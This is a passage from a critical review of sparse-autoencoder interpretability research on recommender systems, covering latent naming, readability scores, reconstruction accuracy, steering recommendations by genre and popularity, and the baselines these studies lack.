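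A purity score means more for a rare label than for a common one. Nearly half of the data points in MovieLens-20M are dramas, so if the smaller dataset used here is similar, a purity of 65% for drama is only modestly better than chance, while 96% for horror is far better. The scores for the top ten are also partly circular, because GPT-4.5 chose the names from the top items. The top 50 is a stronger test, but it doesn't cover the rest of the catalogue, so a latent whose top 50 films are all comedies could also respond to hundreds of musicals.

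If each concept has its own latent, the published purity figures for matrix factorization cover 16 of the 22 film latents but only 10 of the 70 music latents. Some of the other 60 music latents may be just as easy to name, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

### Popularity latents

Arviv and colleagues found a latent for popularity in both of their recommenders, although the autoencoder was not given the items' popularity. With matrix factorization on MovieLens, the ten films that activated the latent most were, on average, in the top 4.4% of the catalogue by popularity. With neural collaborative filtering, they were in the top 1.0%. For the 50 films that activated it most, the figures were 6.3% and 3.7%. The music models gave similar results.

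Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, looked for popularity latents in SASRec with artificial users. They generated histories of 50 items drawn at random from the most popular 10% of the catalogue, and others drawn from the least popular 10%. For each latent they computed Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average for popular histories − average for unpopular histories) / typical standard deviation within the two groups

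A large positive value indicates a latent that responds to popular items, and a large negative value one that responds to unpopular items. The most extreme latent of each type was checked on real users from a film, a beer and a business-review dataset. The ten users who most activated the "popular" latent had watched or reviewed a larger share of popular items than the median user, and the ten who most activated the "unpopular" latent had a smaller share.

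The artificial histories remove the effects of event order and mixed tastes, but popular and unpopular items can still differ in other ways. If most unpopular films in a catalogue are old documentaries, a documentary latent would get a large negative *d*. Comparing popular and unpopular films of the same genre and decade would rule this out. Ahmadov and Mansoury also calculated *d* before the Top-k step set most latents to zero. At that stage, most latents roughly follow a bell curve, much as ordinary units might, so a latent can have a large *d* even if it rarely survives the Top-k step.

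### Names from a language model

Wang and colleagues gave their latents the same ten-case Llama test as the raw units. Across four recommenders and four datasets, they verified 2,077 distinct names for latents and 85 for raw units. That is 24 times as many, but there were also 16 times as many latents to name. The table compares the shares of distinct names that passed, with raw units first and latents second.

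| Recommender | Amazon | MovieLens | LastFM | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 8%, 11% | 3%, 14% | 6%, 14% | 8%, 9% |
| LightGCN | 3%, 13% | 13%, 13% | 5%, 13% | 3%, 9% |
| SASRec | 16%, 16% | 6%, 11% | 13%, 11% | 2%, 17% |
| TiMiRec | 16%, 19% | 11%, 10% | 17%, 23% | 5%, 15% |

For SASRec on Amazon, 10 of 64 names for raw units passed, as did 157 of 1,004 names for latents, or 16% in each case. The share that passed was higher for latents in 13 of the 16 combinations and lower in two. Overall, it was 8% for raw units and 14% for latents. This improvement is much smaller than the number of passing names suggests, and some of it may come from how the test treats negative activations in raw units, which is unclear.

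Some of the published numbers may be wrong. The MovieLens and LastFM results are identical for both matrix factorization (138 of 1,019 names verified) and SASRec (111 of 970). Two such coincidences are unlikely, so someone may have copied the figures from one dataset to the other. Without these four results, the overall share of names verified for latents is still 14%.

The simpler method, based on distinctive words, gives a similar overall result, with the share of verified names rising from 8% for raw units to 14% for latents. For SASRec on Amazon, however, the share rises from 13% to 28%. Llama's names for that model did not improve, which may therefore reflect Llama's limits as much as those of the latents.

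Most latents do not have a verified name. Wang and colleagues report that most latents in the three Amazon models they plotted had confidence scores above 0.6. But half of the ten test cases are inactive, so always answering "inactive" would score 0.5, only one correct answer short of 0.6.

In a separate check, Wang and colleagues measured how often a latent's concept appeared in the model's top recommendation at each activation level. The concept generally appeared more often as activation rose, with no sudden cutoff. This partly makes up for the main test's lack of cases from the middle of the activation range.

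Three recommendation experts also rated how well the names fitted, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 3.89. They rated only 100 cases, all from latents with confidence scores above 0.8, so their ratings don't apply to the large majority of latents that failed the test. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only about 0.36, but it is hard to interpret here because nearly every rating must have been a 4. If 89% of the ratings were 4 and the rest were 3, a kappa of 0.36 would mean that two experts gave the same rating about 87% of the time.

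These names mostly describe the items that activate a latent. Shu and colleagues distinguish this approach from output-based naming, which uses the words a latent makes a language model more likely to produce. In several recent studies of language models, output-based names looked more promising for interpreting and controlling the model. In a recommender that uses dot products, an engineer could easily do the equivalent by taking the dot product of a latent's decoder direction with every item's embedding and reading the titles of the highest-scoring items. Wang and colleagues' method comes close, because it pairs each activation with the item the model ranks first, but that item depends on all the active latents, not only the one being named.

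### Generic labels and the monosemanticity score

Alfasi and colleagues gave the language model Claude Opus 4.5 the titles and categories of the 25 items that most activated each of their 50 latents. The model gave latents 0 to 21 broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", with no consistent subcategory. Latents 22 to 35 leaned slightly towards products for men or women, and latents 36 to 49 had the most specific labels, including types of footwear and accessories. Alfasi and colleagues see this as the broad-to-narrow order that nesting should produce.

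"Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry" describes practically everything in a fashion catalogue, so it doesn't distinguish one latent from another. If the early latents represented broad features, we would expect labels such as "shoes" or "women's clothing". The generic labels are equally consistent with latents that respond to unrelated products. The instructions to Claude also made such latents hard to detect, because they asked for a broad theme and allowed the answer "No clear concept" only if Claude could find no stable broad theme. Claude could always give the department's name as the theme for a mixture of shoes, necklaces and coats.

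Latent 3, an early latent labeled as women's apparel, is an exception. Alfasi and colleagues include it in a group of six latents associated with women's products, which contradicts their statement that this group occurs only among the later latents.

They measured readability with the monosemanticity score, which Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced for image models in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). The score is the average similarity between pairs of items, with more weight on pairs that both activate the latent strongly:

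score = Σ *aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ* / Σ *aᵢaⱼ*

Here *aᵢ* is the latent's activation for item *i*, *sᵢⱼ* is the cosine similarity between items *i* and *j*, and the sums cover all pairs of different items. If films A, B and C from the first example have activations of 2, 1 and 1, their similarities of 0.54 (A and B), −0.45 (A and C) and 0.51 (B and C) give a score of 0.14.

In the original method, the similarities come from a separate image model. Alfasi and colleagues take them from the recommender's own item embeddings, which the autoencoder is also trained to reconstruct. A latent measures how far an embedding extends in one direction, so the items that activate it most already share something in that space. The score can therefore be high for items that are close together in the embedding but share no theme a person would recognise. Wang and colleagues' similarity measure has the same weakness. By that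 measure, the top two items were more alike for latents than for raw units in 15 of 16 combinations.

The score can also be low for a latent that is easy to name. Latent 3 had one of the lowest scores, at 0.076, because its products are spread widely across the embedding space. The highest score was 0.201, for latent 41, which also responds to women's products. Alfasi and colleagues acknowledge that the score and the label measure different things. They also chose the autoencoder's settings to maximize the average score, as did Arviv and colleagues with a similar score based on each latent's top 30 items. A high score in either study therefore results partly from this tuning and isn't independent evidence that the latents are readable.

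### Comparing latents with random directions

Some readable latents could appear by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose latent directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well a few latents could detect a property. The standard tests therefore can't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

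None of the recommender studies described here reports such a baseline for its labels, but we can estimate one for the genre correlations. Klenitskiy and colleagues compared the best of 2,048 latents with the best of only 64 units. If the correlations follow a bell curve, the highest of 2,048 should be about 1.45 times the highest of 64. Random directions would then raise GPTRec's average on MovieLens from 0.20 to about 0.29 without any training. The latents actually averaged 0.44, so more than a third of the improvement could come from having more candidates. This estimate ignores the encoder's ReLU, which could raise or lower the random result.

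The best latents are less likely to be due to chance. Among 2,048 random directions in a 64-dimensional space, the one closest to the horror direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with it. If the units were uncorrelated, a latent along that random direction would have a correlation of at most about 0.4 with horror before the ReLU, well below the measured 0.71.

Another baseline tests whether the recommender itself has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can get readability scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on a trained model. This is less of a problem for a recommender that uses only IDs. If its weights were random, two horror films would have unrelated embeddings, and a latent would respond to both only by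 chance. A latent that groups many films of one genre is therefore good evidence that the recommender has learned something about them.

Latents for single films are much weaker evidence of what a recommender has learned than latents for groups of related films. Even random embeddings give each film its own direction, so an autoencoder trained on an untrained recommender might also produce single-film latents. In GPTRec, Klenitskiy and colleagues found one latent for which *Star Wars: Episode I* accounted for 97% of the strongest activations, and another for which *Episode IV* accounted for 98%. A latent that responded to the whole series was less selective, with Star Wars films accounting for only 69%, but it is stronger evidence because GPTRec had to learn from viewing histories that those films belong together.

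## Whether the separated features drive the recommendations

A latent with a clear name may still have no influence on what the model recommends. In the text-profile recommender that Mamie and van den Bergh examined, one change to the activations reversed a probe's prediction of a user's taste but hardly moved crime films in the ranking. To check for influence, researchers either replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much accuracy the recommender loses, or change one latent and see how the recommendations change.

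### Replacing activations with their reconstruction

Most studies measure the loss with NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which scores a list by how near the top it puts the items the user chose. Each chosen item in place *r* adds 1/log₂(*r* + 1), and NDCG divides the total by the highest total possible. If the researcher holds back one item per user, a list scores 1 when that item comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth, and 0 when it is missing. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten places.

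Wang and colleagues replaced each user's 64-number representation with one rebuilt from eight active latents. The table shows how much of the original NDCG@10 remained.

| Recommender | Amazon | MovieLens | LastFM | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 96% | 93% | 77% | 94% |
| LightGCN | 95% | 100% | 79% | 94% |
| SASRec | 91% | 93% | 76% | 93% |
| TiMiRec | 88% | 97% | 78% | 80% |

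Wang and colleagues describe performance as largely stable, which is fair for most of the table but not for LastFM, where every recommender lost more than a fifth of its score. SASRec, for example, fell from 0.158 to 0.121. All four recommenders were most accurate on LastFM to begin with, so their predictions there may depend on details that eight latents can't represent.

An ordinary autoencoder with eight latents did far worse, scoring 0.011 for SASRec on LastFM. It has to use the same eight directions for every user, while the sparse autoencoder can use a different eight out of 1,024 for each user.

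Accuracy depends heavily on how many latents can be active at once, as results from four studies show.

| Recommender and dataset | Units | Active latents | NDCG kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | 64 | 8 | 93% |
| SASRec, MovieLens-1M | 64 | 36 to 56 | More than 99% |
| GPTRec, MovieLens-20M | 64 | 9 | 87% |
| GPTRec, MovieLens-20M | 64 | 29 | 95% |
| GPTRec, MovieLens-20M | 64 | 102 | 98% |
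| ELSA, MovieLens-25M | 1,024 | 8 | 87% |
| ELSA, MovieLens-25M | 1,024 | 32 | 94% |

The second row comes from Ahmadov and Mansoury, the GPTRec rows from Klenitskiy and colleagues, and the ELSA rows from Spišák and colleagues. The near-perfect results are less impressive than they look because the original layer has only 64 units. An autoencoder with 50 active latents uses nearly as many numbers as that layer, and one with 102 uses more.

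The GPTRec results also show that this test needs a baseline above zero. NDCG@10 was 0.100 originally, 0.098 with 102 active latents and 0.087 with about nine. Klenitskiy and colleagues also trained an autoencoder whose reconstruction explained only 0.01% of the variation in the activations, and the recommender still scored 0.039. Measured from that score, about nine latents preserved 79% of what the layer contributes, compared with 87% when measured from zero.

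Coverage, the share of the catalogue that appears in recommendations, fell faster than accuracy. With nine latents, coverage fell 26%, from 0.217 to 0.161, while NDCG fell 13%. This suggests that a very sparse reconstruction loses niche tastes before popular ones.

The recommender's design also matters. With 32 active latents, Spišák and colleagues raised ELSA's share of NDCG from 94% to 97% by training the autoencoder on cosine similarity instead of squared error. Cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length. This does no harm when the next step is a dot product, because doubling a user's embedding doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. MultVAE passes the embedding through further layers, where length can matter, and the same change badly damaged its recommendations. MultVAE's embeddings were also hard to reconstruct with squared error.

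Spišák and colleagues therefore dispute that sparse autoencoders suit every recommender. All four models that Wang and colleagues tested end by comparing a user representation with item embeddings, which may be why the problem didn't appear in their tests.

NDCG can also stay the same when the recommendations change, because two models may put a user's next film in the same place and fill the other nine differently. Arviv and colleagues compared the original and rebuilt top-30 lists directly. Their measures included Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For the lists A, B, C and B, A, C, two of the three pairs agree, so tau is 1/3.

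Training the autoencoder only to rebuild the embeddings produced recommendation lists that agreed poorly with the original ones. Adding the loss computed through the frozen recommender improved the agreement, but as the weight on that loss grew, the gains tapered off and the latents became less sparse. The monosemanticity score, which measures readability, peaked at an intermediate weight, so the autoencoder that best preserved the recommendations did not score highest.

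Alfasi and colleagues report an NDCG@10 of 0.0033 for their nested autoencoder and 0.0032 for an ordinary one. They give no score for the unmodified recommender, so we can't tell how much either autoencoder reduced ranking quality.

A good reconstruction means the latents together contain most of what the recommender needs. It is weak evidence about any single latent, and no evidence that the latents are readable, since the raw units reproduce themselves perfectly but are still hard to read. The reconstruction also uses the latents nobody could name, which were about 86% of those Wang and colleagues tested with Llama. Rebuilding the activations from the named latents alone would show how much of the model's behaviour the names cover, but none of these studies reports doing so.

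### Changing one latent

To test a single latent, a researcher changes its value, runs the decoder, and passes the result to the rest of the recommender. This is called steering. Raising a latent by *δ* adds *δ* times its decoder direction to the activations. If the recommender then takes a dot product, each item's score changes by

*δ* × (decoder direction · item embedding)

In the earlier example, two units store three tastes. The table shows what happens when an engineer raises the horror latent from 0 to 1 for a user who likes only westerns.

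| Film | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Western | 1 | 0.5 |
| Musical | −0.5 | −1 |

The horror latent is labeled correctly here, but raising it also lowers westerns and musicals because the three directions overlap. Side effects therefore don't prove that a label is wrong.

Wang and colleagues multiplied SASRec's latents by −10 or 10, one at a time. Among users with that latent already active, they counted how often its concept appeared in the top ten recommendations.

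| Dataset | Latent × −10 | Unchanged | Latent × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9.3% | 30.1% | 43.2% |
| MovieLens | 3.8% | 35.7% | 47.5% |
| LastFM | 11.2% | 23.3% | 32.3% |

The related concept moved in the expected direction on all three datasets. Other concepts changed by at most 0.5 percentage points on average, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of precision. However, that average covers many concepts, most of them unrelated to the latent. Raising a latent for romantic comedies could considerably change the number of musicals recommended without affecting the average much.

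Multiplying by 10 also takes a latent far outside its usual range, and Wang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the changed lists. Multiplying a latent that is at zero leaves it at zero, so this kind of steering can strengthen or reverse a taste but can't introduce one.

Klenitskiy and colleagues avoided that limit by setting the latent to a fixed value. They tested the best latents for five genres in GPTRec, using values from −10 to 10. Each genre's share of the top ten rose steadily with the value of its latent, from close to zero at large negative values to very high levels at large positive ones.

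One user's list was mainly action films and thrillers. Setting the science fiction latent to 2 kept some of those films and added several science fiction films. Setting it to 5, higher than nearly all values in the data, made every film science fiction, but many were still action films or thrillers, so the list still reflected the user's other tastes.

Most side effects made sense. Raising the children's latent reduced dramas, thrillers and crime films, and raising the fantasy latent brought in more adventure films. In the music data, raising the rap latent also brought in more hip-hop. Some of this overlap arises because one film in the catalogue can have several genres.

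NDCG and coverage usually fell by less than 10% for values between −2 and 2, but the losses could be large above 5 or below −5. Strong suppression did as much damage as strong promotion, because removing one genre fills the list with the genres least like it.

Klenitskiy and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect each genre, then added its direction to the activations. These supervised probes steered recommendations about as well as the autoencoder did. The autoencoder matched them for science fiction, action and fantasy, did worse for children's films, and did better for westerns. This is a good result for a method trained without genre labels. The probes' average correlation with genre was 0.7, compared with 0.44 for the autoencoder's latents, so a direction that tracks genre more closely does not necessarily steer recommendations better.

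MultVAE shows the same difference more sharply. Spišák and colleagues measured how selectively latents responded to the tags that users had written, and by one of their two measures MultVAE's latents were the most selective of the three sets they compared. To steer, they scaled each user's latents to add up to 1 and then blended in the chosen latent:

new latents = (1 − *α*) × user's latents + *α* × chosen latent

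For each tag, they tried both the latent that best represented it and the latent whose activity was most unique to it. With ELSA and an *α* of 0.1, both gave relevant lists with more of the target films, although the unique latents reached only some of the films in each group. With MultVAE, the representative latents failed completely because many tags shared the same ones. The unique latents did better, but not as well as with ELSA. An engineer who used the selectivity score to decide which model to steer would have chosen MultVAE, the worse of the two.

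This test was also favourable to steering. For each user, Spišák and colleagues held back a random fifth of the films and steered towards the tag that most distinguished them from the rest. A real system would not have the held-out films, so the user would have to say what they wanted.

The effect was much weaker in the fashion recommender. Alfasi and colleagues took the six latents associated with women's products and multiplied them by 1.5 or 0.5 for 50 users. Women's products made up 53% of the top 50 recommendations before the change, 54% after the increase, and 52% after the decrease, a shift of about half an item per list in each direction. The altered lists shared 97% of their items with the originals.

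This is weak evidence, although Alfasi and colleagues call it causal validation. They don't report what happens when six random latents are scaled, or how much a one-point change could vary with a different 50 users. The direction of the change was at least consistent. Lowering the latents reduced categories such as lingerie and bras and increased neutral ones such as jeans, while multiplying them by factors from 2 to 16 gradually raised the women's share.

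The effect may be weak because of the set-up. Factors of 0.5 and 1.5 are mild compared with −10 and 10. The autoencoder was also trained only on item embeddings, but the intervention changed the latents of users. User embeddings can have a different distribution, and a latent that is readable for items may not represent the same thing for users.

An engineer can also steer an item instead of a user. Arviv and colleagues raised a genre-related latent in Bob Dylan's embedding in their music model, and Dylan entered the top 30 for listeners who preferred metal, contemporary pop or electronic music and had shown no interest in him. This shows that the intervention can control the ranking, but it does so by making the model's description of Dylan less accurate.

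### Steering popularity, with a control

The effect of changing a latent is stronger evidence that the latent drives recommendations if random changes of the same size don't produce it. Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, made this comparison for popularity bias, the tendency to recommend items that are already popular. They used artificial users to find popularity latents in SASRec, then lowered those associated with popular items and raised those associated with unpopular ones. The size of each change depended on how strongly the latent was associated with popularity and how much it normally varied.

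They measured the result with the Gini index, which is 0 when the system recommends every item equally often and approaches 1 when a few items get all the recommendations. The control added random noise to the same number of latents. The table shows the results for MovieLens-1M.

| Latents changed | Gini, steering | Gini, noise | NDCG@10, steering | NDCG@10, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.749 | 0.749 | 0.117 | 0.117 |
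| 1,024 | 0.747 | 0.739 | 0.117 | 0.112 |
| 2,048 | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.117 | 0.113 |
| 3,072 | 0.702 | 0.737 | 0.114 | 0.110 |
| 4,096 | 0.668 | 0.739 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

When Ahmadov and Mansoury changed all 4,096 latents (the last row), steering spread recommendations far more evenly than noise did, for the same loss of accuracy. This comparison involves no selection of latents, although they credit selection for the benefit. In the second row, which covers the quarter of latents most strongly associated with popularity, noise lowered the Gini index more than steering did, but lost more accuracy. On this dataset, the benefit came from pushing thousands of latents in the right directions, whereas on Last.fm the first 1,024 latents produced most of the improvement.

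Ahmadov and Mansoury later added a stricter control by applying the same adjustments to randomly chosen latents. At the middle of three thresholds for choosing latents, the Gini index on MovieLens was 0.670 for the popularity latents and 0.744 for random ones. On BeerAdvocate, the values were 0.791 and 0.844. On Yelp, they were closer, at 0.814 and 0.827, and at the strictest threshold the random latents did slightly better. The choice of latents therefore clearly mattered on two of the three datasets.

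The later study also found that lowering only the popularity latents made recommendations more even, while lowering only the unpopularity latents made them less even. On MovieLens, most of the change came from the first few latents, which seems at odds with the earlier table. The results are not directly comparable, though, because the two studies built their artificial users differently and this test changed only one type of latent at a time.

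Suppressing the popularity latents reduced accuracy more than boosting the unpopularity latents did. We would expect this if the popularity latents carry information the recommender needs, since popular items are often good predictions.

### What steering proves about a name

Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but how much this supports the latent's name depends partly on where the researcher intervenes. Wang and colleagues changed the user's representation just before the comparison with items. Raising a latent there necessarily favours items whose embeddings point in its direction. They had also chosen the names partly from the items the model ranked first when the latent was active, so the steering test draws on much of the same evidence as the name.

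Klenitskiy and colleagues intervened after the first of three transformer blocks. The change had to pass through two more blocks to reach the scores, so it could have had no effect on them, as in the text-profile recommender. This makes a match or a mismatch between a latent's label and its effect more informative. For example, BERT4Rec's supposed western latent mainly raised war films.

Steering doesn't show that the recommender normally relies on a latent. An engineer could average the embeddings of the horror films, subtract the average for the whole catalogue, and add the difference to a user's embedding. Horror films would generally rise in the ranking because of where they lie in the embedding space, whether or not the model has a separate horror feature.

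A test of how a latent affects recommendations in normal use must set it to values it normally takes. GPTRec recommended only science fiction films to one user. Setting the science fiction latent to zero removed only some of those films, so the rest must have depended on other latents. Setting it to −2 removed them all, but this latent is never negative in ordinary use. The zero setting therefore helps explain how the model produced the list, although an engineer could use −2 to change it.

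A failure to steer is also ambiguous, because the six fashion latents may have little influence, or other latents may carry the same information and make up for the change. Ablating the six latents together with any others that respond to women's products would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Criticisms from research on language models

Sparse autoencoders came to recommenders from language models, where one of several criticisms is that their training is unstable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Of 131,000 latents from the language model Llama 3 8B, only about 30% matched between runs. Top-k autoencoders varied more than those with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating latents as a useful way to break down activations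 rather than as a complete list of the features a model uses.

Little research has checked whether retraining an autoencoder on a recommender produces the same latents. Klenitskiy and colleagues trained five autoencoders for each setting because the latents' average correlation with genres varied between runs. They averaged the scores but did not report whether the same latents reappeared. Wang, Spišák, Ahmadov and their respective colleagues all used Top-k autoencoders, the less stable type, and did not report comparing latents across runs. A latent labeled "romantic comedies" might therefore have no counterpart after retraining.

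As described earlier, autoencoders with partly random components, and autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, can score nearly as well on readability as normally trained autoencoders on trained networks. None of these recommender studies trained an autoencoder on a randomly initialized recommender as a baseline. Ahmadov and Mansoury steered random latents, which is a useful control for the effect of an intervention but doesn't test whether the latents' names are better than chance.

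Another problem is feature absorption, where a "horror" latent fails to activate on slasher films because a narrower latent already represents them. The usual remedy is the nested Matryoshka design. Alfasi and colleagues chose it, citing results from language models in which it reduced absorption with slightly worse reconstruction. They didn't measure absorption in their own latents, so its benefit for recommenders is untested. In the sensitivity scores from Klenitskiy and colleagues, GPTRec's horror latent was inactive on 11% of the horror data points, and absorption is one possible reason.

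Small autoencoders have a related weakness. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with too few latents merges features that tend to occur together. Autoencoders trained on recommenders seem especially prone to this, because tastes are correlated and some of these autoencoders have only 22, 50 or 70 latents. The first level of the nested fashion autoencoder has only five. A nested design could therefore reduce absorption but increase merging.

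The most practical criticism of sparse autoencoders is that simpler methods often perform better. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, tried to detect harmful requests to a language model. Ordinary linear probes outperformed probes that used a few autoencoder latents, particularly on kinds of request missing from the training data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) gave their reply in their paper's title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

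Researchers have tested this criticism on recommenders more than they have tested the other criticisms, with mixed results. Probes identified genres much better than latents did and steered recommendations by genre about as well, so an engineer who has genre labels gains little from an autoencoder. Popularity steering compared better with its alternatives. On MovieLens and BeerAdvocate, it spread recommendations more evenly than five methods that adjust or re-rank the finished scores, at similar accuracy. On Yelp, two of those methods spread recommendations more evenly than popularity steering did but lost more accuracy.

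However, the popularity study did not test the simplest alternative. An engineer could subtract the average activations for unpopular histories from the average for popular ones and steer along the resulting direction, without an autoencoder. If this worked equally well, the latents would not improve control over popularity.

The argument for discovering features without labels is stronger in recommenders than in many other settings, because catalogues have labels for so little of what people respond to. To build a probe for anime, someone must first think of anime and label the films. GPTRec's autoencoder produced an anime latent without either step.

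### Production-scale rankers

None of the studies discussed here examined the internals of a ranker in production use. All the teams trained their own recommenders on public datasets, including those with industry ties, at the recommendation company Recombee and at Sber AI Lab. A platform may have examined its own ranker privately. Wang and colleagues mention large industrial systems only as a possibility for future work.

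The compute needed for the autoencoder is unlikely to be the obstacle. Wang and colleagues point out that it depends on the width of the layer and the number of latents per unit, not on the size of the whole recommender. With 64 units and 16 latents per unit, the encoder has 16 × 64², or about 66,000, weights. With the 1,024 units in the main layers of Kuaishou's largest models, it would have about 17 million, which is small for a production system. Spišák and colleagues have trained autoencoders on embeddings with up to 2,048 units, and Ahmadov and Mansoury needed less than an hour of training for each dataset.

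The amount and variety of data are further from production scale. The largest catalogue in these studies, from the Amazon fashion data, has 182,207 products. That data covers about 1.1 million users, and Alfasi and colleagues trained on only 40% of them. Meta's advertising system handles more than a billion items, many of them short-lived, so engineers there would have to keep checking whether the latents' names still fit.

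Large platforms also recommend in stages. A retrieval model picks candidates from the catalogue, a ranker scores them, and a further step may reorder the result. If the retrieval model picks no horror films, raising a horror latent in the ranker can't add any. Wang and colleagues suggest training autoencoders at several stages and comparing them. They expect to find broad tastes at retrieval and finer ones later, but they haven't tested this.

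Engineers would also want to avoid losing accuracy in reconstruction, since even 2% could matter on a large platform. When steering, they can avoid this loss by multiplying the change in a latent by that latent's decoder direction and adding the result to the original activations. Klenitskiy and colleagues steered this way when they compared latents with probes.

The larger gap in the evidence is that all of these steering tests used recorded behaviour, so no users saw a steered list. NDCG is higher when a list matches what people chose without steering, so it can fall because of the change a user asked for. Someone who turns up a science fiction control wants films that their history wouldn't have predicted, and only a test with real users can show whether they like the result.
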